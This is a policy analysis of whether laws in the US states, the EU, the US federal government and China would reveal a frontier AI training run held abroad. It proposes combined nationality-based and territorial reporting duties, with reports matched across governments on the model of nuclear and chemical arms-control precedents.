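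The duty would also reach only as far as American control of the chip supply. Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, but a Chinese developer that trains on Huawei chips in China is beyond any practical American reporting duty. BIS did warn in May 2025 that using certain Huawei chips could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology, but Beijing will not help enforce that claim. Richardson and colleagues expect that foreign buyers may adopt substitutes over time or rearrange their supply chains to reduce their exposure to American rules, and a worldwide reporting condition would give them one more reason to do so.

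## Which laws in force in late 2026 would bring a run held abroad to a government's notice?

As of December 2026, no American law is known to require a developer to tell a government about a training run in advance. The laws that come closest cover large models wherever they are trained, but most of the reports they require are due only when the developer releases a model or starts using it. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act requires a notice based on the amount of compute, and that notice can be due much earlier.

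### Who counts as a developer under the state laws?

All three state laws cover frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes after the original run. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by treating those stages as separate runs, as it might have under BIS's 2024 proposal, or by dividing the work among several countries.

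The California text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or who has "initiated the training" of one and intends to use that much compute. New York's law has the same wording, so in both states a company becomes a frontier developer on the first day of a large run. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, leaves out the words about intention, so a developer could argue that the law does not cover it until its run passes 10^26 operations.

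None of the definitions depends on where a company is incorporated. A Singapore subsidiary that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer. If its parent's engineers start the run from California, the parent has arguably "initiated" it, which would make the parent a frontier developer too.

The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a rich group from avoiding these duties through a small subsidiary. But a new company with few sales is not "large", even if it spends $400 million of investors' money on a run. It must still publish a short report when it releases the model and report serious incidents, but the laws' million-dollar penalties apply only to large developers.

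Cloud operators that only rent out machines have no duties under these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only host or use other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York law.

### What connects a developer to the state?

SB 53 has no clause saying whether a developer must train in California, do business there or offer its model there to be covered. A court would have to decide, starting from the usual presumption that a California statute applies only within California.

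Moving the run to Malaysia would probably make no difference for a developer headquartered in San Francisco, because any failure to publish or file would still occur in California. A French company that trains in Norway and sells access to Californians is a harder case, though the sales give the state a plausible connection. If the company had no customers, staff or machines in California, the state would have very little claim over it.

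Section 1425 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, limits the law to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State." A model trained entirely in Malaysia is therefore covered if the developer makes it available to a customer in New York. It may also be covered if researchers in a Manhattan office designed part of it, since that seems to count as developing the model "in part" in the state.

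The clause covers developers whose models are developed, operated or made available in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the law more narrowly, as applying to developers who make their models available there.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the clause could help the law survive a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far states may burden trade beyond their borders. In 2023, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. That decision also helps New York argue that it regulates models offered in New York, wherever the developer trains them. The argument would not help if a model's only link to the state was a few weeks' work by one engineer there.

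Illinois's law requires a large frontier developer to register before it may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model wholly or partly in the state, but the sections on safety reports and incidents do not mention location. A court might apply the registration section's limit to the whole law, or it might conclude that the legislature deliberately left the limit out of the other sections.

### What does the developer have to report?

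In all three states, the main report is due when a developer deploys a new frontier model, meaning it makes the model available to others. By then, the developer must publish the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a few similar facts. A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part.

None of the laws requires this report to state the training compute, the dates of the run or the country where it took place. Developers also publish similar documents about smaller models, so an official could not tell from the document alone that the run had passed 10^26 operations. The developer posts the report on its website instead of filing it with an agency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with the EU's law, which requires disclosure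 directly to regulators.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Developers give their names, addresses, main owners and contacts. New York requires a renewal every two years and Illinois every year, or sooner if the information changes materially. The state learns from the filing which companies to watch, but not what they are training or where. A developer that fails to register can owe $1,000 a day.

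Only a serious incident can require an unscheduled report. Developers must report one within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If someone copied a model's weights from a data center in Malaysia, the theft would meet the definition of a "critical safety incident" only once it had led to death or injury. Training abroad makes such a theft more likely, but the state might not hear about it for months, if at all.

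Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois, unlike the other two states, requires annual independent audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028, as does the duty to publish a safety framework, a document describing how the developer manages catastrophic risks. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which could include training records kept abroad. If the auditor read those records in Malaysia, that would probably not count as an American state exercising its power there, because the developer hires the auditor. But the auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and published its reports, and doesn't have to list training runs.

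Section 1429 lets New York's AI office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could arguably use that power to demand notice of planned runs without a new law, although the clause's examples are safety documents and information about incidents.

### A model trained abroad and used only inside the company

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco trains a model in Malaysia and uses it only for its own research. The developer doesn't have to file a release report because it never deploys the model. Giving outside testers access doesn't change that, because none of the three laws counts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model as deployment.

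The developer would still have to send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. These summaries are the only routine reports under SB 53 that could reveal an unreleased model. They would arrive after the training, and the developer need not include the size or location of the run.

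A large developer must describe in its published framework how it assesses the risks of internal use, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. So although the developer only has to summarize "any assessment" it makes, it could be fined for assessing nothing. A developer below the revenue limit doesn't have to send these summaries.

New York requires the same summaries, but only for models with a connection to the state. If the San Francisco company's staff built and used the model entirely in California and Malaysia, the New York law would not apply. If employees in Manhattan used it over the internet, the company could argue that the model was operating in Malaysia, where the chips are, since the statute does not define "operating". Illinois also requires quarterly summaries, and it is similarly unclear how far its law extends.

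Few officials see the summaries, either. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an amendment removed internal-use assessments from the public reports and had confidential summaries sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead. SB 53 expressly allows that office to pass incident reports to the federal government but has no such provision for the summaries. New York's law allows its office to pass on both. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Until they do, federal officials might not know about an internal model that California knows about.

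### The EU's duty to notify

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or of learning that the model will reach it. According to the preamble, developers can know this before training ends because they allocate compute in advance. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total before the main run begins.

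An American company that trained in Malaysia for European customers would therefore have to tell the Commission, possibly before or soon after the start of the run. But the duty depends on the European market, so a company that has not decided whether to sell there can argue that it doesn't owe a notice yet, and one that keeps its model out of Europe may never owe one. Internal use is less clear. Under the preamble, a company's own model is exempt if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A company using a large model only for research in California would still have a strong argument that it had placed nothing on the EU market.

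### The federal government's voluntary framework

President Trump revoked the 2023 reporting order. On June 2, 2026, he signed Executive Order 14409, which gives the government a chance to examine some new models before their release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order directs federal agencies, but participation is voluntary for companies.

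The National Security Agency leads a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefense. A model that does well enough becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days.

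Whether a model qualifies depends on what it can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it or where. The framework is also meant to let developers ask the government whether a system still under development might qualify. A developer training in Malaysia could disclose its run early this way, but it could also say nothing. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to participate or the criteria are too narrow. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in early November that the government would not disclose how the framework works, so outsiders can't easily judge how large any gaps are.

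On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

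These events give developers a strong reason to show their models to the government before release, but they do not create a duty to report training. The department acted against finished models it already knew about, and its power to stop a release does not help it find an undisclosed run in Malaysia. Export controls would also be harder to use against a French company that trained in Norway, because they depend on a link to American territory, goods or technology.

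### China's draft export controls

China's proposal would apply when technology leaves the country. On October 16, 2026, two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the national list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 are in AI, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. Exporters would need a license for restricted technologies and could not export prohibited ones. The prohibitions would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.

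AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes the same distinction, citing a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television. A foreigner could use a Chinese model online without an export license, but putting the model on a server abroad would come under the controls.

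The controls could therefore affect a Chinese developer's run in Malaysia without being aimed at it. If the developer copied an existing restricted model to the Malaysian machines for further training, officials might treat the copying as an export. If it trained a new model there from scratch, it would send only code and data. It might still need a license if the code contained a listed technology, though perhaps only if someone else in Malaysia could obtain it. The developer could argue that it was only renting machines and had transferred nothing to a foreign party. Bringing the finished weights back to China would be an import.

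News reports on the draft do not mention a compute threshold or a duty to report training. If the developer applied for a license, Chinese officials might learn about the run before it began, but only because the application described the technology and its use. The draft is not yet in force. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. This registration concerns finished models, and two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed it for open releases and overseas licensing by October 22, according to ChinaTechNews.

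### How early would a government know?

Suppose a company based in San Francisco decides in March 2027 to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in Malaysia, starting on September 1. Its cluster averages 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so the run takes

(3 × 10^26) ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 7.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 87 days,

and ends in late November. The company uses the model internally from December and releases it at the end of March 2028.

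Under the 2024 US proposal, companies would have reported their plans six months ahead, so the company would have told BIS by April 15, 2027. California might first learn of the model from an internal-use summary in early 2028, and the company would publish its public report with the release in March. The state would learn about the model more than three months after the run ended and about eleven months after BIS would have learned of the plan.

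The EU's notice would come much sooner if the company already intended to sell the model in Europe. At this speed the run passes 10^25 operations in

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^5 seconds, or just under three days.

Even if the company waited until it had crossed the threshold, the two weeks would end around September 18, more than two months before training finished. The Commission could still ask questions during the run.

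Reporting at release has some advantages. By then the developer can test the model, so its report can describe dangers it could only have guessed at in a notice six months before the run. A market-based duty also covers French or Chinese developers that BIS's proposal would have missed. But a government that first hears of a model at its release can no longer ask the host country to inspect the run, or ask the developer to protect the weights better during training.

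The table assumes that a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations entirely outside the United States, the EU and China.

| Law or policy | Tie | Trigger | Timing | Result for the run abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | None stated; clearest for a developer based in the state | Release, internal-use risk assessment or serious incident | At release; usually every three months; within 15 days | Reports on the model, but no duty to disclose the run |
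| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Same as California, plus registration | At release; usually every three months; within 72 hours | Same as California, if the model has a link to New York |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 1, 2027 | Same as New York for registration; none stated for other duties | Same as New York, plus annual audits from 2028 | Same as New York | Same as California, but an auditor may see training records |
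| EU AI Act, in force | Placing the model on the EU market | More than 10^25 operations | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing the model will reach it | Notice to the Commission, possibly before the run ends; probably none for a purely internal model |
| Executive Order 14409, in force | None; participation is voluntary | Developer offers access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No report unless the developer volunteers |
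| China's draft export controls, not in force | Technology leaving China | Export of a listed technology | Before the export | Possibly a license application from a Chinese developer; no duty to report the run |
| 2024 US proposal, never in force | Developer's nationality, or an individual's location in the US | Planned run above 10^26 operations | Up to six months before the run | Report from a US company; none from a foreign company or subsidiary |

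## Can the two designs be combined?

A state can require reports from its own developers wherever they train and from everyone who trains on its territory. If parent companies also had to report for the subsidiaries they control, this combined duty would cover four of the five versions of a run compared earlier, all except the one in which a foreign company trains abroad. When two countries have such duties, officials can also check a run by comparing the developer's report to its home government with the data center operator's report to the host government.

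### One law with two ties

An American version could start from BIS's 2024 proposal. Its nationality part would cover companies organized or headquartered in the United States and the foreign companies they control. Its territorial part would cover anyone who trains a model on computers in the United States.

The territorial part of the law should refer to the location of the computers. Deleting the word "individual" from BIS's definition of a covered U.S. person would not be enough, because a French company that rents machines in Virginia over the internet may not be "located" in the United States. A further clause would require operators of large clusters to report each large job and name the customer.

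An American company that trained in Virginia would fall under both parts of a combined duty but would need to file only one report. If it trained in Malaysia, it would still report to BIS, but American law could not easily make a Malaysian operator report as well. A combined duty in one country therefore covers more runs, but it doesn't produce a second record of a run abroad. That would require the host country to keep its own register of clusters and jobs and share the entries.

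### How officials would match two reports

Nuclear inspectors already compare reports in this way. Under the additional protocol of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a state that exports certain nuclear equipment reports the item, quantity and place of intended use every quarter. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) explains that the agency can then ask the importing state to confirm delivery. The importer has 60 days to answer, citing the reference number of the exporter's entry, and writes "not received" if the goods never came.

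A duty to report training runs could use the same method. The developer's home government would give each reported run a number, the developer would pass it to every operator it used, and the operators would cite it in their reports. If a developer split a run among three countries, the three operators' reports would have the same number, so officials could add up the operations.

The two reports would also need to cover the same dates, give the customer's legal name and ultimate parent, and use the same convention for counting operations. Without a shared convention, the two counts could differ by a factor of two even if both parties reported honestly.

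Matching reports across borders is hard even for nuclear material. According to *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the International Atomic Energy Agency receives about 900,000 reports of nuclear transactions a year, about 500,000 of them on transfers. Its software pairs about 95% of the domestic transfers but only 25% of the foreign ones. Officials could match training runs by hand, since there would be far fewer of them, but two governments would still have to keep their records in compatible forms.

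The operator must also have useful information to report about the job. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud operators can probably develop ways to tell training from other work, and to estimate the compute used, from billing records and basic technical data, without reading the customer's code. It warns that a customer could disguise a training run, though this would usually make the run less efficient.

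Officials could find several kinds of mismatch.

| Developer's report to its home government | Operator's report to the host government | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A run at a named site | No such cluster or job | The operator failed to report, the site is below the host's threshold, or the developer named the wrong site |
| No run | A large job for the developer or its subsidiary | The developer left out a run, the home country's rule doesn't cover the subsidiary, or the job was not training |
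| More operations than the rented machines could perform | Number of chips and hours of rental | One of the figures is wrong, or part of the run took place elsewhere |
| Far fewer operations than the machines could perform | Number of chips and hours of rental | The machines were idle, slow or doing other work, or the developer left out some training |

If the developer doesn't report a split run, the operators will have no number to cite, and officials would have to search the operators' reports for the same customer. Heim and colleagues argue that hiding a run this way gets harder as runs grow, because a run ten times the threshold would need at least ten large enough operators. Under the American threshold, the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, would have needed at least five operators.

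Matching the two reports is much less useful when the developer owns the data center, since both then come from the same company. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" both in this case and when the operator and developer are close partners. They suggest extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and possibly direct inspections. The host could also compare the company's figures with the electricity the grid company delivered.

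### When the cluster could have done four times as much

Suppose an American developer reports 8 × 10^25 operations of training at a Malaysian data center over 37 days. This is below the American threshold of 10^26, so assume that the combined duty covers all training on any registered cluster. The Malaysian register gives the cluster's top speed as 10^20 operations per second. In 37 days, or about 3.2 million seconds, it could have performed at most

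10^20 × (3.2 × 10^6) = 3.2 × 10^26 operations,

which is four times the reported amount.

No cluster works at top speed for weeks, so the difference of 2.4 × 10^26 operations, which would be enough for two runs above the threshold, overstates how much unreported training could have taken place. At 40% of top speed, the cluster would have performed 1.28 × 10^26 operations in the whole period. The reported training would have taken about 23 days, and in the remaining 14 the cluster could have performed another 4.8 × 10^25 operations, too few for a run above the threshold.

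That is too little for a second run above 10^26. But if the developer used those operations on the same model, the true total would be 1.28 × 10^26, above the threshold. A company that understated one run to stay below the threshold could leave a gap of this size.

A separate hidden run of 10^26 operations would fit only if the cluster averaged 56% of the top speed listed in the register, which is for 16-bit arithmetic. That is more than large 16-bit runs usually achieve. The hidden run would fit easily if the developer used 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster, so the developer's report should state which number format it used.

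The comparison proves that the developer's figure is physically possible and that the cluster had capacity to spare, but not that anyone trained a second model. The machines may have stood idle, served chatbot users or worked for another customer. They may also have done only the reported run, at 25% of top speed.

Job records would narrow this down. If the operator's logs show that a bank rented the cluster for the last 14 days, the developer has probably told the truth. If they show that the developer had every machine for all 37 days, BIS could question the developer's engineers under oath about the unexplained time, and Malaysian officials could examine the logs at the site.

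A mismatch in the other direction would be much stronger evidence. If the developer had reported 8 × 10^26 operations, the cluster could not have performed them in 37 days, even with 8-bit numbers, so either a figure would be wrong or the developer would have used another site. But a developer that wants to avoid attention will understate its training, and matching is weakest at detecting that.

### Two arms-control treaties that use both ties

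The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires its member states to apply its ban to people and companies. Under Article VII(1), each state must prohibit the banned activities "anywhere on its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction" and extend its criminal law to the same activities "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality". A Canadian who makes nerve gas in Malaysia would therefore be committing a crime under the laws of both countries.

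The nationality clause covers only natural persons, meaning human beings. A state may extend the ban to its companies' conduct abroad, but this article doesn't require it to. For AI, the nationality clause would have to cover companies too.

The article also concerns banned acts, whereas AI training is legal. The convention's reporting system is separate and mainly territorial. According to a checklist for legislators from the OPCW, the organization that oversees the convention, national law must require people and companies to report the information their government needs for its declarations. The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) covers extraterritorial application in its penal provisions, separately from the chapter on licensing and declarations. The treaty is thus a good precedent for using both nationality and location in one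 article, but a weaker one for requiring a company to report its work abroad.

The kit suggests that chemical traders should alert the authorities when they doubt a buyer's purpose, for example because the buyer is unlikely to need the full quantity for permitted uses. This idea would also suit cloud operators, who could alert officials when a customer rents far more machines than its stated work requires.

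The IAEA's Model Additional Protocol of 1997 (INFCIRC/540) is a closer precedent because it requires states to report lawful research. Article 2.a.(i) covers work on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material, such as developing a centrifuge. A state must declare such research "carried out anywhere" if it is "funded, specifically authorized or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of" that state. Under the IAEA's guidelines, states should make a separate entry for each location, including those in other countries.

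Under Article 2.b.(i), a state must make "every reasonable effort" to report research in which it is not involved, but only if the research takes place on its territory and concerns enrichment, reprocessing or the processing of certain nuclear waste.

The protocol therefore requires a state to report work abroad only if the state is involved in it, which according to the guidelines can mean ownership, funding, administrative control or licensing. If an American company paid for its own enrichment research in Malaysia without any such involvement, only Malaysia would have to report it. Private companies conduct most of the largest AI training runs, so under an AI treaty with the same wording, only the host country would have to report most runs abroad. To cover those runs, the treaty would have to base the duty on a company's nationality or on who controls it, instead of on state involvement.

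The timing would also need to change. States update these research declarations once a year, by May 15, and a large training run can begin and end between two updates.

AI training also leaves less physical evidence than nuclear activity. The IAEA can compare a state's declaration with equipment purchases and with environmental samples, which may contain traces of nuclear material. Officials could compare an AI developer's report with chip sales, but a finished computation leaves nothing for an inspector to sample.

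### Reporting to the customer's home government

A combined duty works better if governments agree on who receives which report. Heim and colleagues propose that American cloud companies report customers based in allied countries to those countries' governments, and that these reports satisfy the American requirement. The United States could make this arrangement conditional on receiving some of the information.

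Suppose a French developer rents machines in Norway from an American cloud company. Under the Commerce Department's 2024 cloud proposal, the company would have reported the run to the US government. Under the arrangement Heim and colleagues propose, it would report to the French government, which would pass on what the two governments had agreed to share.

This should reduce disputes over privacy. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, and Heim and colleagues expect similar challenges if the US government requires reports on European customers. The number of chips a company rents is not personal data, but names, contact details and internet addresses can be. The French government can also more easily question a developer headquartered in Paris.

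The drawback is that the United States would learn only what France chose to send, perhaps after the run had ended. The agreement would also need an ownership test, because otherwise a Beijing company with a subsidiary in Singapore could appear as a Singaporean customer. Norway, as the host, might hold the best records of the machines. It would make sense to send them all to France, which could compare them with the developer's report.

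For wider cooperation, Heim and colleagues suggest a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates national rules against money laundering. They acknowledge that while most governments want to stop money laundering, some may see lighter AI rules as a way to attract investment, much as Ireland has attracted multinational companies with low corporate taxes.

### Data embassies

A host country can also agree to let another country's law apply inside a data center on its territory, an arrangement known as a data embassy. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces this arrangement to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg.

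Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, which the Saudi communications regulator published in April 2025, would extend the idea to foreign companies. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes three types of hub. Private and extended hubs would depend on an agreement between Saudi Arabia and a "guest country". In an extended hub, the foreign government would have to guarantee that the operator complied with the rules, according to Out-Law's *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. A virtual hub would serve customers from a "designated foreign state", and Saudi Arabia would not necessarily need an agreement with that state.

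The virtual hub matters most for ordinary cloud customers. O'Connell explains in *KSA* that the law of a customer's home state would govern the customer's content in the hub, and that the state's courts and authorities could order the content disclosed. If Saudi Arabia designated the United States, an American court could demand a developer's training records from the hub without conflicting with Saudi law. The order might not cover the operator's own records of chips and hours, because these may not count as the customer's content.

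EnterpriseAM cites a Bloomberg report that data embassies could give the United States control over computing power in Saudi Arabia and help keep advanced military AI from China. But a data embassy only lets a foreign law apply, so the reporting duty has to be in that law.

A badly drafted data embassy agreement could remove one of the two reports. If Saudi Arabia had its own register of training jobs but agreed not to apply Saudi law inside a hub, the hub's operator might no longer have to report to it. The home government would then have only the developer's account. Such an agreement should keep the host's reporting requirement in force and, ideally, let officials from both countries inspect the site.

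The host country could also withdraw. Reed Smith notes that, under the draft law, the Saudi Council of Ministers could end any hub arrangement for reasons of national security. The draft is not known to have become law, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* describes it as not yet enacted.

### What an AI treaty would have to settle

No treaty in force is known to require reports on AI training runs. Several of the proposed agreements surveyed in *How to Catch a GPU* set compute thresholds, but a treaty's jurisdiction clause, not its threshold, determines which country is responsible for a run.

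If the clause covered training "on the territory" of each member, an American company's run in Malaysia would be Malaysia's responsibility alone. "Under its jurisdiction" is broader, since a state has some jurisdiction over its companies abroad. But a government that wanted to do less could read it to mean only its territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids much of this doubt by covering territory and nationality in separate paragraphs.

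An AI treaty could combine the two designs. One provision would require each member to collect reports from everyone who trains on its territory, and another would require it to collect reports from companies based in or controlled from its territory, wherever they train. A third could give members 60 days to confirm or correct another member's entry, as the IAEA does for nuclear equipment. Sixty days may be too long if officials want to inspect a run before it ends.

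### Double reporting, secrecy and conflicting orders

A second report would take the developer little extra work, especially if governments adopted a common form and let the developer reuse its first report. But it would also add little information, because the developer would be repeating the same claims. The host government should therefore ask mainly for the operator's account, and could accept a short notice from a foreign developer whose home government shares its reports.

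The loss of secrecy is a more serious drawback. Information about a planned run is commercially valuable, and a host government might pass it to a local competitor or its intelligence service. Heim and colleagues point out that Chinese law obliges companies to assist with intelligence work, and that the US government used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts.

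Governments can limit the risk by exchanging only what they need to match two reports: the run's number, the site, the dates and the operations. They do not need to exchange the test results or the measures that protect the model's weights. Heim and colleagues would also consider having operators report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would protect honest customers better, but governments could no longer match reports routinely.

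In the longer term, a technique called confidential computing might let a chip certify how much training it has done without revealing the data or the model. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found that researchers had worked less on applying the technique to training than to checking finished models.

It may be simpler for Malaysia to send its operator's records to BIS than for BIS to send a developer's figures to Malaysia. The U.S. Defense Production Act restricts disclosure of what companies tell the government, so BIS might need special permission to share the figures.

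The combined duty doesn't resolve the conflict when the US government demands information that the host country forbids the company to send. Congress faced a similar problem with emails and other data that American cloud companies stored abroad. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires those companies to produce data under American orders wherever they keep it, and allows agreements with other governments to reduce legal conflicts. But these agreements cover criminal investigations, so a reporting duty for AI would need its own agreements.

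Until it had one, the United States could excuse any developer whose host country forbade disclosure. Developers that wanted to avoid reporting could then choose countries with strict secrecy laws. A better rule would excuse the developer only if the host government supplied the missing information.

### The run that stays outside

Even a well-designed combined duty would miss a training run in a non-participating country if the developer and the compute operator were also from non-participating countries. The clearest case is a Chinese company that trains on Huawei chips in China. Neither the company nor the operator would have to report to a participating government, so there would be no reports to match.

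Heim and colleagues discuss a "club approach", in which the United States and its allies would sell advanced chips only to countries that adopted the oversight rules. This could persuade a country such as Malaysia, whose data centers depend on Nvidia chips, to adopt them. It would do little about a training run that used Huawei chips, and Heim and colleagues warn that it could hurt the American chip industry.

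Poorer countries may have other reasons to stay out. Abungu and colleagues argue that Global South countries have long influenced international rules through the stories they adopt about their own interests. In climate talks, one such story was that moving away from fossil fuels would hold back economic growth. If these governments come to see highly capable AI as essential to their development, they may treat a reporting duty as another obstacle. They would have more reason to join if they were also told what foreign companies were training in their data centers.

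If a run still falls outside the reporting rules, other governments would have to rely on chip sales data, satellite images of large data centers, their intelligence services and whatever the developer chose to publish.
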